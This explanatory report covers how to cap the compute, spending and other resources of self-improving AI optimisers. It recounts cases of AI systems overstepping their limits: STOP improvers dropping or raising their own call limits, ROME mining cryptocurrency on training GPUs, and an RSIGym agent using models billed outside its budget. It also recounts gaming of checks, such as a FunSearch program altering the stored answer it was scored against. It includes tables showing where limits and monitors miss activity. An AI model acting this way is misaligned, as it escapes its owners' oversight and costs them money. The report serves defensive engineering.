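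Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, measured how often generated code ignores a restriction. STOP begins with a short program, the "improver", which asks a language model for better versions of some code and returns the version with the highest score. STOP then runs the improver on its own code for a set number of rounds, without changing the language model.

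Zelikman and colleagues first wrote limits into the improver on how often it could call the language model and the scoring function, and on how many answers it could request per call. Later versions of the improver often left these limits out as a "simplification". When nothing strictly enforced the limits, most of the generated programs stayed within them at first, but programs that ignored them performed better, so the search identified those as improvements. At least one program tried to raise its own limits. Zelikman and colleagues then moved the limits into the description of the scoring function, which the improver does not rewrite.

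The researchers had two language models produce 10,000 improvements each, with and without a warning in the code, to measure how often the generated code would run outside the sandbox. The table gives the rates, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Version of the code | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 0.42% (0.31–0.57%) | 0.12% (0.07–0.21%) |
| Warning included | 0.46% (0.35–0.61%) | 0.17% (0.11–0.27%) |

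The rates were slightly higher with the warning, but the differences were not statistically significant. The GPT-4 figures make it unlikely that the warning halved the rate, but a small effect is possible. Zelikman and colleagues counted cases with a simple text search, which may have missed less obvious cases and included some harmless code. Both models date from 2023 or earlier, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current models.

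A rate of 0.42% still matters in a long search. If each of $n$ rewrites independently has this chance of ignoring the restriction, the probability that at least one does so is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0042)^n$$

which is 34% for 100 rewrites and 98.5% for 1,000.

Generated code can also interfere with the measurement. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which evolves code to search for mathematical constructions, compared each program's output with a stored correct answer. One of its developers, Alex Novikov, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* that an evolved program changed the stored answer to make it easier to match. The incident didn't involve computing resources, but a resource meter within the program's reach would be just as vulnerable.

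### GPUs diverted to cryptocurrency mining

ROME is a language model trained to carry out long tasks with software tools, such as repairing code. In one stage of training, the model attempted many tasks and the training software reinforced the actions that earned high scores. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on ROME, describes a platform that runs each task in its own sandbox with restricted network access. The report's account of what went wrong does not specify which of these restrictions were active at the time.

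A firewall reported a burst of security violations from servers that were training a model. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The developers first suspected a configuration error or an intruder, but the violations recurred across several runs. They compared the times with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the model was using tools and running code. The model's logs showed that it had started the actions that caused the traffic.

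According to the report, the model also set up an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and used GPUs assigned to training to mine cryptocurrency. The mining took computing power away from training and raised costs. The report does not give the number of GPU-hours, the amount of money or the number of runs affected, or explain how each episode ended. The developers responded by creating training examples that teach the model to avoid unsafe actions, which is a soft limit on resource use.

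The task instructions did not include mining, and the tasks did not require it. The report calls the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of using tools under reinforcement learning. "Instrumental" suggests that mining helped the model towards a goal, but the report does not show that it raised the model's score or that the model had any use for the money. The model may have repeated commands from its training data, which included command-line sessions from developer forums, or discovered mining by trying tools more or less at random. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing scores from episodes with and without mining and examining what the model did just before mining began.

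A firewall that monitored network traffic exposed the mining. A cap on GPU-hours might not have, because the GPUs were already assigned to the training run and a meter that counts only hours would have recorded mining as training. The cap would still have limited the loss to the hours granted.

Agents that leave a sandbox may not be looking for computing power. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that they seemed to have done so mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

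### Budgets checked by a separate service

*RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence on how recent AI agents handle a budget. The researchers asked each agent to improve another language model by changing its training data, training settings and "harness", the code that runs the model and connects it to tools. Six agents each worked on five benchmarks, covering software engineering, command-line tasks, mathematics, science questions and practical skills such as office work. Each of the 30 runs had a budget of $500 for services such as training and model calls.

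The agents could not reach the limiter. Each worked in a container without GPUs and had to request training and other heavy computation from remote services. Before carrying out a request, the remote service checked with a separate authorisation service that the run had permission and money left. The remote service recorded the cost only after the work was complete, so a run could go somewhat over budget. When the budget ran out, the agent could buy nothing more, and any training in progress stopped. The agent could check its balance at any time.

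For each benchmark, Meng and colleagues calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score of 1 the agent had closed:

$$\frac{\text{final score} - \text{initial score}}{1 - \text{initial score}}$$

For example, Claude Opus 5 raised the software engineering score from 17.67% to 50.33%, which closed 40% of the gap. An agent's "RSI-Index" is the average fraction of the gap it closed across the five benchmarks. The table shows each agent's results and its total spending over five runs, out of $2,500.

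| Agent | RSI-Index | Spending | Share of budget | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4809 | $1,910.39 | 76.4% | 44.92 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.4528 | $2,083.50 | 83.3% | 31.99 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.4343 | $1,095.60 | 43.8% | 39.19 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.4093 | $1,342.53 | 53.7% | 19.33 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.3321 | $861.75 | 34.5% | 17.55 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2079 | $161.73 | 6.5% | 16.03 |

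Together the agents spent $7,455.50 of $15,000, about half. This is evidence against the claim that such systems always spend their full budgets. The GPT agents ended their runs voluntarily, and GPT-6 Sol submitted its work on two benchmarks without completing any test of it during development.

Part of the explanation is probably that these agents decided when to submit. AlphaLab's dispatcher, by contrast, keeps assigning work, and its reported campaigns all ran to their cap. Whether a system uses its whole budget seems to depend on the program around the language model as well as the model. The scheduling program is closer to AlphaLab in this respect.

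Spending more did not reliably produce better results. The two agents that spent least also had the lowest scores, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored higher than GPT-6 Astra while spending about $250 less. Extra training often lowered scores. Meng and colleagues compared ten pairs of model versions, and the version with more training scored lower in eight. Each comparison used only a small set of tasks, so it indicates little more than the direction of the effect.

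They also repeated four runs with the budget doubled to $1,000, using Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on software engineering and command-line tasks. Three of the four scores improved, but Claude Opus 5 scored 0.0599 lower on the command-line tasks. Both of Astra's gains were under 0.03, or seven more successes in 300 attempts and five more in 267.

Each combination was run only once, so these results do not establish a trend. If the attempts are independent, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of just under 0.04 from chance in the scoring alone. Both of Astra's gains are smaller than this standard error, and the loss is less than twice its size. Larger budgets might still help, but these results give an owner little reason to expect that.

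None of the four runs used its whole budget. On the command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 spent $440.11 (88%) of the smaller budget and $868.65 (87%) of the larger one. In this pair of runs at least, spending grew almost in proportion to the budget, but the final score was lower with the larger budget.

In another run, which comes closer to self-optimisation, the language model Qwen3.8-27B tried to improve itself. One retrained version raised the score on six tasks from 0.5816 to 0.7500, so the model selected it. On all 37 tasks, however, that version scored 0.5626, slightly below the original's 0.5666. A search that relies on small tests can keep using compute on changes that only appear to help.

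The authorisation service covered only requests that went through the platform. In one run, Claude Opus 5 found access to language models that the experiment billed separately and made 15 successful requests, worth about $0.06 at list prices. These requests bypassed the budget and broke a rule that allowed the agent only one outside model as a source of training data.

A separate agent that monitored each run live reported the requests. Meng and colleagues then stopped the run before the monitored agent had submitted anything, and excluded that run from their results. They describe only this one case, alongside 41 reported runs, but their figures can't show how many cases the monitor missed.

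There is more evidence about what this agent was doing than about what ROME was doing. It checked its balance before and after the requests, so it was testing whether they counted against the budget. Meng and colleagues stopped it so early that we don't know whether it would have gone on to use the free access heavily.

The cost was trivial, but the $500 budget would not have stopped it from growing. The scheduling program poses the same risk if it can find a second account for model calls, because its dollar cap would limit only spending on the metered account.

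In a different run, the agent had no access to the public internet. Early on, it tried to set up a connection that the rules did not allow, and the network controls blocked the attempt. It went on to spend $468.99, or 94% of its budget, and its final score was lower than that of the model it had started from.

### How common overruns are

An owner cannot estimate from detailed accounts of single cases how likely an overrun is. Two recent publications are relevant to that likelihood, though neither counts incidents directly.

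OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of software security risks, includes "unbounded consumption" among its ten main risks for applications built on language models. The term covers applications that lack proper controls on their use of resources. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that unbounded consumption rose from tenth place in 2025 to sixth in 2026. SC Media links the rise to growing concern about exhausted resources and budgets, which is weaker evidence than an increase in recorded incidents.

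OWASP, as quoted by SC Media, describes a long conversation in which the cost per turn rises from about $0.001 to about $0.50 by the hundredth turn, because the model must process everything that came before. If the cost rises steadily, the 100 turns cost about $25, compared with $0.10 if every turn cost the same as the first. No single request is large enough to trigger a rate limit, but many such conversations together can cost hundreds of dollars.

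The security company Forcepoint simulated another of OWASP's scenarios, in which an agent consults a source that keeps suggesting more topics to research. Without adequate limits, the agent made 500 calls at a simulated cost of $10. An agent with a call budget, a depth limit and an automatic stop made one call for two cents. The researchers chose both the 500-call maximum and the price per call, so the dollar amounts are only illustrative. The protected agent also did almost no research, so its limits may have been too strict for real work. Forcepoint told SC Media that it had not yet seen this scenario outside a demonstration.

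Cognizant (2026), an IT services company, surveyed 250 senior managers of technology spending at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. It reports that 97% of the organisations had seen an AI agent's session exceed its expected cost or activity. This figure is less alarming than it sounds, because a company that has run thousands of sessions is counted even if only one slightly exceeded expectations.

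A more useful figure is that 36% reported a material effect on their budget or operations, which would be about 90 of the 250 organisations. But respondents decided for themselves what counted as material, and Cognizant gives no amounts. It also uses the article to promote its own product for controlling AI costs, so it has an interest in making the problem look common. Cognizant acknowledges that the survey does not prove that runaway sessions caused the budget overruns that 72% of the organisations reported.

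In the same survey, only 32% of the organisations had a mechanism that automatically stops an agent when it keeps repeating itself, the least common of the safeguards listed. Fewer than half had decided, for most of their workflows, when a person should step in. Respondents needed less judgement to answer these questions than the ones about material effects, but the answers are still self-reported, and the company that collected them sells a remedy.

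### Bugs, edits and unmetered use

The table sorts the documented cases by how the excess use arose. It lists The AI Scientist's restarts as a bug, which assumes that nostalgebraist's explanation is right. It lists ROME under unmetered use because, in the developers' account, nothing measured what the model was doing with its GPUs, though something may have counted the hours.

| Kind | Case | Where the limit was | What stopped it |
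|---|---|---|---|
| Bug | Xerox PARC worm | In each segment of the worm | A stop message from a separate program |
| Bug | Morris worm | In the worm | Administrators, site by site |
| Bug | The AI Scientist restarts itself | No effective limit on processes | A person |
| Bug | The AI Scientist fills nearly a terabyte | No effective limit on storage | Not reported |
| Edit to a reachable limit | The AI Scientist raises its time limit | Apparently in the experiment script | Not reported; the released version has the limit outside the script |
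| Edit to a reachable limit | STOP drops its call limits | In the improver's own code | The set number of rounds |
| Unmetered use | ROME mines cryptocurrency | In the sandbox, with no check on what the GPUs were doing | Not reported; firewall alerts exposed it |
| Unmetered use | An RSIGym agent uses separately billed models | In an authorisation service that did not cover them | The researchers, after a report from the monitoring agent |

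## Choosing what to count and how much to allow

The AI Scientist had a time limit but still saved nearly a terabyte of files, because nothing effectively limited its storage. The owner of the scheduling program should therefore list everything the program could use up before deciding how much of each to allow. The table covers nine resources, with example limits for the 64-GPU cluster.

| Resource | Example limit | Risk of leaving it out |
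|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 2,000 in total, 8 GPUs at once | The search goes on for as long as the cluster is free |
| Memory | 64 GB per job | Other users' jobs on the same machine crash |
| Processes | 50 at once, 5,000 started | Workers crash and restart all night |
| Storage | 500 GB | Saved versions of the scheduler fill the shared disk |
| Network traffic | 100 GB, to listed addresses only | Work moves to computers that the meter does not cover |
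| Model tokens | 200 million | Each call includes a longer history than the last |
| Money | $500 for model calls | A more expensive model multiplies the bill |
| Elapsed time | 14 days | A stalled run keeps its memory and disk space |
| Copies of the program | 1 | Each copy begins with a full set of limits |

Totals for GPU-hours, network traffic, tokens and money spent only go up, so the owner can set a budget for the whole run. Memory and storage can be released and reused, so they need a limit on how much the program uses at any one time. Processes need both a limit on how many run at once and a limit on how many are started in total, because the worm at Xerox PARC never had too many live segments but started new ones all night.

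Spending needs its own limit, separate from the one on tokens, because the program might switch to a model that costs ten times as much per token. Ye and Tan repeat an account of two agents that spent eleven days asking each other for clarification, in a system with no budget and no live monitoring of costs. The bill was $47,000, or about $4,300 a day. A limit of $100 a day would have kept it to $1,100.

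The limits also have to fit together. Eight GPUs running for 14 days can use 2,688 GPU-hours, so the program can reach its budget of 2,000. With a deadline of seven days it could use only 1,344, and the budget would have no effect.

To see which limit will run out first, Ye and Tan take the largest fraction used of any of them:

$$u(t) = \max\left(\frac{t - t_{\text{start}}}{\tau},\ \max_i \frac{c_i(t)}{b_i}\right)$$

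where $\tau$ is the time allowed for the run, and $c_i(t)$ and $b_i$ are again the use and budget of resource $i$. If the scheduling program has used 1,200 GPU-hours (60%), $450 (90%) and five days (36%), then $u$ is 90%. A warning set for 80% would already have reached the owner, who might otherwise have looked only at the GPU-hours.

### Why one measure is not enough

Counting only GPU-hours, which cost the most, would save the owner effort but could leave other heavy use uncounted. A replay of a day's cluster jobs, for example, may also run on ordinary processors. If a rewrite moved the replays there, they would use none of the budget, even if each one took ten times as long and occupied machines that other users need. A program that keeps any change that lets it run more tests within its budget would keep that rewrite.

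Counting only tokens has a similar weakness, because a call to a tool such as a database may use none. For this reason, *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for protecting agents against attacks that waste their resources, limits the number of tool calls, the time each call takes and the size of its result. A larger result also uses more tokens later, because it usually goes into the next request to the language model.

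A computer's usage records leave out some of the resources a program uses, such as people's time. In *Beyond Code Generation*, a review of research on coding agents, Bhati (2026) proposes adding up the cost of a finished software change from nine items, including repeated tests, people's time for review, and repairs after something goes wrong, but gives no figures for them. For the scheduling program, reviewers' time could easily be the scarcest resource. If an administrator needs half an hour to check each new scheduler before it goes live, 100 candidates would take 50 hours, so the owner might allow only five a week.

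### Ethereum's gas

An owner can measure every operation in one unit and cap the total, instead of setting many separate limits. Ethereum does this with gas. Its rules fix how much gas each operation uses, and whoever submits a transaction sets its gas limit and offers a price per unit. Each block, or batch of transactions, also has a gas limit. *GASOL* (2019), which presents a tool for estimating gas use, explains that the rules assign storage a large amount of gas to protect a resource that the whole network has to replicate.

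If operation $k$ uses $g_k$ gas and runs $n_k$ times, a limit of $L$ requires

$$\sum_k g_k n_k \leq L$$

If each run of operation $k$ counts as $g_k$ toward the limit $L$, a program that uses its whole limit on that operation can run it $L/g_k$ times. Halving $g_k$ doubles that number, and if $g_k$ is zero, the limit does not restrict the operation.

In September 2016, an attacker on the Ethereum network exploited an operation that looks up the size of another account's code. The operation used only 20 gas, even though every participant's machine had to read from disk to run it. Wilcke (2016) warned in *The Ethereum network is currently undergoing a DoS attack* that the attacker was using it roughly 50,000 times per block. Buterin (2016) reported in *Transaction spam attack* that some blocks took 20 to 60 seconds to check, and that the network produced blocks at between a third and a half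 of its usual rate.

The 50,000 lookups used one million gas, which cost about $6 at the August 2017 prices that Chen, Li and colleagues (2017) use for illustration in *An Adaptive Gas Cost Mechanism for Ethereum*. They also describe a second attack, which used the operation that deletes a contract. This operation used no gas even when it created a new account, and the attack left about 19 million accounts that took up disk space across the network.

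The quickest remedy was to lower the total gas allowed per block. Buterin asked miners, who assemble the blocks, to cut this limit to about a third. Three weeks later, *Announcement of imminent hard fork for EIP150 gas cost changes* (Swende, 2016) recommended a further temporary cut to 500,000. Lower limits slowed the attack but left less room for ordinary transactions, which were already having trouble getting into blocks.

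A lasting fix required new prices. *EIP-150* (Buterin, 2016) proposed them two days after the first attack, and they took effect in October.

| Operation | Gas before | Gas after |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the size of another account's code | 20 | 700 |
| Copy another account's code | 20 | 700 |
| Look up an account's balance | 20 | 400 |
| Read from a contract's storage | 50 | 200 |
| Call another contract (three variants) | 40 | 700 |
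| Delete a contract | 0 | 5,000, plus 25,000 if this creates an account |

At the new rate of 700 gas each, 50,000 lookups would use 35 million gas, more than six times the new recommended limit of 5.5 million per block. A block containing only lookups could fit about 7,857. A second rule change then removed the empty accounts.

The new prices were still wrong in places. Chen, Li and colleagues ran individual operations 50 million times each and found that two kinds of division used the same amount of gas, although one took 10.4 seconds and the other 45. They measured only processor time, so their results don't show whether disk access was priced correctly. Later evidence suggests that its price was too low. The Ethereum Improvement Proposals' *EIP-1884* reported measurements of every operation, in which reading storage and accounts took up the most processing time. The security company ChainSecurity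 (2021) reported that an attacker could still make a block take more than 70 seconds to execute. The Ethereum Improvement Proposals' *EIP-2929* roughly tripled the prices of the affected operations. It took effect in April 2021, nearly five years after the first attack.

One reason is that these lookups get slower as the network stores more data, so a price that starts out correct becomes too low unless someone raises it. Chen, Li and colleagues suggest raising an operation's price automatically when programs begin to use it much more often. This worked in their tests on a private network, with little extra cost for ordinary users. But a self-optimising algorithm often changes which operations it uses because it has found a better method, and this rule would charge it more for doing so.

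Buterin chose the new prices to limit the data read when processing a block to 8 megabytes. The cluster's owner can set such a limit directly, for example by capping how much data the scheduling program reads from the shared disk each hour. A direct limit holds even if every price is wrong, but it prevents the program from trading one resource for another, such as using more tokens to save GPU-hours when that would be cheaper overall. For an unattended optimiser, that seems a small loss compared with the risk of a wrong price.

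### Budgets for workers

Suppose every process receives 100 GPU-hours and starts two more processes. After ten generations there are 2,047 processes with 204,700 GPU-hours between them, although none has exceeded its own limit. If each child's budget comes out of its parent's, all 2,047 share the original 100 GPU-hours.

Ye and Tan state the rule as a conservation law. If a parent has a budget $B$ of some resource and child $j$ receives $b_j$, then

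$$\sum_j b_j \leq B$$

The rule applies separately to each resource. The parent can divide the budget equally, in proportion to each task's estimated difficulty, or according to what the children request. Ye and Tan suggest reserving 10–15% for coordination and surprises. With 2,000 GPU-hours and 10% in reserve, the scheduling program could give nine workers 200 each. A worker that finishes after using 120 returns the other 80 to the reserve, which then holds 280 for any worker that needs more.

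Nine workers can all run during the same hour, so elapsed time does not have to be divided among them. Each worker can have any deadline no later than its parent's.

Since the 2016 repricing, Ethereum has also let a contract that calls another pass on at most 63/64 of its remaining gas, so the caller still has some left if the call uses up everything it received. On the cluster, the same rule would let a program with 2,000 GPU-hours pass on at most about 1,969, leaving about 31 to collect results and clean up. The amount available shrinks with each call in a chain. Buterin estimated that this and the higher gas charge for each call would in practice limit chains to about 340 calls, down from about 1,024.

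In Ye and Tan's framework, budgets are part of a contract

$$C = (I, O, S, R, T, \Phi, \Psi)$$

which specifies the inputs $I$, the required output $O$, the tools and skills $S$ that the agent may use, its resource budgets $R$, the time allowed $T$, the criteria for success $\Phi$, and the conditions $\Psi$ that end the work whether or not it succeeded. An agent that delegates work writes a contract for each child, subject to the conservation law. Ye and Tan tested the framework in four experiments, using small Gemini models with training data up to January 2025.

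In the first experiment, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another tested it and asked for revisions. They attempted each problem once without a contract and once with one. Without a contract, they had up to six rounds of revision. With a contract, they had three rounds, six model calls and 50,000 tokens, and their instructions showed how much was left. Average use fell by 90%, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461, and its variance was 525 times lower. Variance is measured in squared tokens, which makes the change look larger than it is. The standard deviation fell by a factor of about 23, from roughly 72,700 tokens to 3,200.

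This saving must have come from the limits on rounds and calls, the information about the remaining budget, or both, because no run with a contract can have reached the limit of 50,000 tokens. A single run of that length would have brought the variance to about 31 million, three times the reported value. Model calls fell by half, from 9.0 to 4.5 per problem, while tokens fell by a factor of ten, so the average call used about a fifth as many tokens. The experiment does not show whether calls used fewer tokens because the agents were told their remaining budget or because fewer rounds left them with less history to process.

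The agents also solved fewer problems, 37 (52.9%) instead of 42 (60.0%). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but the result is compatible with a true loss of roughly 16 percentage points. Although the experiment is good evidence that the restrictions saved tokens, it is weak evidence that they didn't reduce the number of problems solved.

The second experiment tested delegation. Three agents researched, analysed and wrote up 50 topics, with a total budget of 100,000 tokens. Ye and Tan report no conservation violations, meaning the agents' budgets never added up to more than the total. The software checked this before granting a budget, so the result mainly shows that the check worked. Agents could still exceed their budgets, because the exact number of tokens in a model call is known only when the call ends. One agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before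 the software stopped it. If the other two had used a combined budget of 60,000 in full, the total would have been 116,000.

The variance in report quality scores was 26.7 times lower with contracts, but most of this difference comes from one disastrous run without a contract. Excluding that run reduces the factor to 1.4.

In the third experiment, a model solved 50 logic puzzles under three kinds of contract. Its success rate was 70% with a 30-second limit and no extended reasoning. With 90 seconds and a medium amount of reasoning, the rate was 86% and the model used 75% more tokens. The share of attempts that ran out of time fell by the same 16 percentage points, from 26% to 10%, so the longer deadline may have helped as much as the reasoning did.

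In the fourth experiment, agents had to write urgent messages in 24 crisis scenarios. Limits on revision and a threshold for acceptable quality reduced token use by 23%, with no significant change in quality. One agent without a contract kept evaluating its draft and never submitted it. Only the second experiment involved agents with delegated budgets, and none of the four involved a program that rewrites itself.

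### How large the budget should be

The conservation law divides a budget but does not set its size. Chen, Lyu and colleagues base each budget on past runs. An owner can use a simpler version of their method in four steps.

The first step is to find out how much each past run needed, using only runs that finished and whose results someone verified. If an old limit stopped a run at 1,000 GPU-hours, the owner knows only that it needed at least that much. Treating 1,000 GPU-hours as its full demand would carry the old limit over into the new one.

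A run can also need more budget than it uses if the limiter makes reservations. For jobs that run one after another, the budget needed is

$$Y = \max\left\{\sum_{j=1}^{m} c_j,\ \max_{1 \leq j \leq m}\left(\sum_{\ell < j} c_\ell + q_j\right)\right\}$$

where $c_j$ is what job $j$ used and $q_j$ is the amount reserved for it. Suppose a run had used 1,540 GPU-hours before its last job, which reserved 60 and used 20. The run used 1,560 in total, but it needed a budget of 1,600. When jobs run at the same time, their reservations add up.

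Demand is harder to define for an algorithm that fills all available capacity, because its past runs used whatever the owner allowed. The owner should count only what each run used before it first produced the result the owner later accepted. If a run found the accepted scheduler after 900 GPU-hours and kept searching until 3,000, its demand was 900 GPU-hours.

The second step is to choose how often a normal run may hit the limit. For a share $\alpha$ and $n$ past runs, the owner sorts the demands from smallest to largest and takes the one at position

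$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 20 runs and a 5% tail, 21 × 0.95 = 19.95 rounds up to 20, which selects the largest demand, say 1,600 GPU-hours. If the next run is similar to the past 20, it is equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the new order, so the chance that it needs more than all the others is 1 in 21, or 4.8%.

With 10 runs the position is 11, so there are too few data; a 5% tail needs at least 19 runs. An owner with 10 runs could accept a 10% tail, for which the largest of the 10 demands is enough, or collect more runs under supervision. Chen, Lyu and colleagues treat the demand of an unfinished run as infinite, so the 5% rule gives no answer if even one of 20 runs is unfinished. Tolerating one unfinished run takes 39 runs.

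The third step adds a margin for differences between past and future runs. A margin of 25% raises 1,600 GPU-hours to 2,000, the limit in the table of resources. Chen, Lyu and colleagues add only 2%, but their agents used fixed steps and tools for tasks such as customer service. The scheduling program changes its own code, so its next run may differ much more from the last 20.

The last step is to compare the result with the loss the owner can bear, here $5,000. At $2 per GPU-hour, 2,000 GPU-hours cost $4,000. If the program also uses up its $500 for model calls, the total is $4,500, which is within that limit. If past demand had suggested 3,000 GPU-hours, the total would be $6,500, and the owner would have to accept a larger loss or allow fewer GPU-hours. Allowing fewer is less risky for the scheduling program than for a contract algorithm, which might return nothing.

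Chen, Lyu and colleagues say that their calibration does not guarantee that the budget will cover a given share of future runs. Their version is more elaborate because it fits an estimate to part of the data and then corrects it using the rest. The simple version's 4.8% holds only if the next run is similar to the past ones, and every rewrite the scheduling program keeps makes this less likely. The budget is therefore an estimate of what the program needs. The tolerable loss is firmer because it depends on the owner's finances and not on the program's behaviour.

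Bhati proposes dividing the 95th percentile of compute use by the median for similar tasks. If the median run needs 1,000 GPU-hours and the 95th percentile is 1,600, the ratio is 1.6 and one limit suits nearly all runs. A ratio of 10 would suggest that the owner has grouped small and large tasks together and should set a separate limit for each kind.

### What a cap costs in performance

A cap sized this way will stop some runs that would have produced a better result. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a result that such a cap could have prevented. The company gave agents the open AI safety problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do, whereas two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. The agents worked for 800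 hours in total and used roughly $18,000 of computing. If they spent at an even rate, a limit of $4,500 would have stopped them a quarter of the way through.

The figures are Anthropic's own, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size it sells. Even so, large budgets are not always wasteful.

Other evidence suggests that larger budgets often bring little benefit. Ye and Tan cite a 2025 finding that allowing agents more tool calls did not alone improve their performance, but telling them how much budget remained helped them use larger budgets. In RSIGym, one of four scores fell when the budget doubled, and the gains in two others were small enough to be chance. Bhati reports that attempts at SWE-Marathon, a set of very long programming tasks, used 27.2 million tokens on average, but no tested system succeeded more than 30% of the time on its first attempt.

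The right cap depends on the task, so an owner needs to estimate it for their own program. On the logarithmic curve used earlier for the scheduling program, raising the cap from 2,000 to 4,000 GPU-hours adds 6.9 points. If a point is worth $200, the extra computing costs $4,000 and adds about $1,400 of value, so keeping the 2,000-hour cap saves money. If scores in past runs were still rising steeply when the program reached its cap, the owner has a good reason to raise it.

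### Why a compute cap does not cap capability

A compute cap limits how much hardware time a program uses, but a program that improves its own code can do more with the same amount. As a test, Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model, and the code must still pass the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

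If the scheduling program sped up its replays that much, its 2,000 GPU-hours would cover as many tests as 104,000 did before, which is more than the whole cluster could have supplied in two months. On the logarithmic curve, the value at the cap would rise from 76.0 to 115.5 points, higher than the 107.4 points the original program could reach by running all 64 GPUs for a month with no cap.

Most owners will probably see speedups far smaller than a factor of 52. Anthropic measured that speedup on one small task, relative to starting code that a person could make four times faster within a day. Gains on code that engineers have worked on for years are usually much smaller. But even the 0.7% that AlphaEvolve recovered for Google was extra capacity from existing machines, which a cap on the number of machines would not have prevented.

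The rise from 3 to 52 in eleven months also came from better models, not from a larger allowance for the test. The scheduling program gets its rewrites from an outside language model. If the provider replaces that model with a stronger one, the program may suddenly become more capable, even though its own code and limits have not changed.

The owner could limit the number of tests as well as the GPU-hours, so that faster replays would not allow more search. This helps, but a better model can propose better rewrites, so the program can improve more per test. An owner worried about what the program might become able to do has to examine its abilities directly, and do so again whenever the program or the outside model changes substantially.

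Such changes also outdate the budget. If replays become 52 times faster, a run that once needed 1,600 GPU-hours needs only about 31. A limit of 2,000 GPU-hours would then allow 65 times as much search as the most demanding past run required, so the owner should repeat the sizing procedure with runs of the new version.

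## Placing enforcement outside the algorithm

When the scheduling program asks to start another job, a simple limiter allows the job if

$$\sum_j m_j + q \leq L$$

where $m_j$ is the metered use of each earlier job $j$, $q$ is the most the new job could use, and $L$ is the limit, here 2,000 GPU-hours. A program that can change any of these terms can get more computing. Raising $L$ to 4,000 doubles the budget. So does a meter that reports half of what each job uses, or deleting the record of the first 2,000 GPU-hours.

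A program under a resource limit may read the limit, the meter and the record of past use, but it must not be able to change them. The permissions of the account it runs under determine what it can change, because each time the program rewrites itself, the new version runs with the same permissions as the old one. If that account can write to the limits file, the program could change the file even if it has never done so before.

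### The reference monitor

The rule applies a much older idea from computer security. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported on how the US Air Force could let people with different security clearances share one computer and write their own programs on it. Until then, computer security had mostly meant keeping outsiders away from the machine, which does not stop a user with a legitimate account from writing a program to switch off the operating system's controls. Anderson's panel therefore assumed that such a user already had access. An optimiser's owner should make the same assumption about the code the optimiser generates, which can remove a limit even without a hostile purpose.

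The panel recommended a *reference monitor*. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the requesting program may do. Anderson requires the checking mechanism to always run, to be tamper-proof, and to be small enough to analyse and test completely.

RSIGym's authorisation service did not always run, since one agent found models that the experiment billed separately. The limit, the meter and the record all need protection from tampering, because the check depends on them. The mechanism also has to be small enough for the owner to find out whether it meets the other requirements. If the routes to the GPUs run through a million lines of code, nobody can confirm that every route goes through the check.

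Exemptions are a common way to lose this protection. Anderson argues that if a system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must be small and tamper-proof. For example, an owner might exempt a clean-up script from the meter so that it can always finish. If the scheduling program can edit that script, it can add its own work to the script and run it without a limit.

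Anderson's example of a system that fails is a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware kept each user's program within its own area of memory. But programs had to go through GCOS to read or write files, and GCOS mostly ran with the memory check turned off. GCOS as a whole couldn't serve as the checking mechanism either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it several times.

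A cluster has the same weakness if a job-submission service with administrator rights runs the optimiser's scripts under the service's own account, because the limits on the optimiser do not apply to the service.

### Where a limit can sit

The table compares nine places where an owner could put a limit on the scheduling program.

| Place | Who can change the limit | What it can count | What it misses |
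|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in a prompt | The program, if it writes its own prompts | Nothing | Whatever the model does anyway |
| Check in the program's own code | The program | What the program records about itself | Code that skips the check |
| Parent process | Any program under the same account | Running time and direct child processes | Processes that outlive their parent; jobs on other machines |
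| Operating-system kernel | The machine's administrator | Processor time, memory and processes on one machine | GPU-hours; other machines; paid services |
| Virtual machine | The host's administrator | Processors, memory, disks and GPUs assigned to it | Paid services and jobs that it requests elsewhere |
| Cluster scheduler | The cluster's administrator | GPUs and hours for every submitted job | Work that starts outside the scheduler; paid services |
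| Service gateway | The gateway's operator | Requests, tokens and dollars | Requests that take another route |
| Cloud account | The account's administrators | Everything the provider bills to it | Other accounts; use that the provider has not yet billed |
| Power or hardware supply | People who control the equipment | Machines and electricity | Who is using them and for what; paid services |

Limits lower in the table are generally harder for the program to change but less precise. A gateway can calculate the price of each model call before forwarding it, whereas a power supply cannot distinguish a replay from cryptocurrency mining. An owner can use both kinds of limit by setting the less precise one slightly higher. For example, the gateway might stop model calls at $500 and the provider's account might stop them at $600, so the account's limit applies only if the gateway fails.

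A parent process is less secure than it looks. The owner might write a launcher that starts the scheduling program and kills it after 14 days. Although the launcher is separate from the program's code, the program can edit the launcher's file or stop it from running if both use the same account. A launcher that kills only the process it started may also leave that process's workers running. A launcher is useful for ending an ordinary job on time, but an unattended optimiser needs something stronger.

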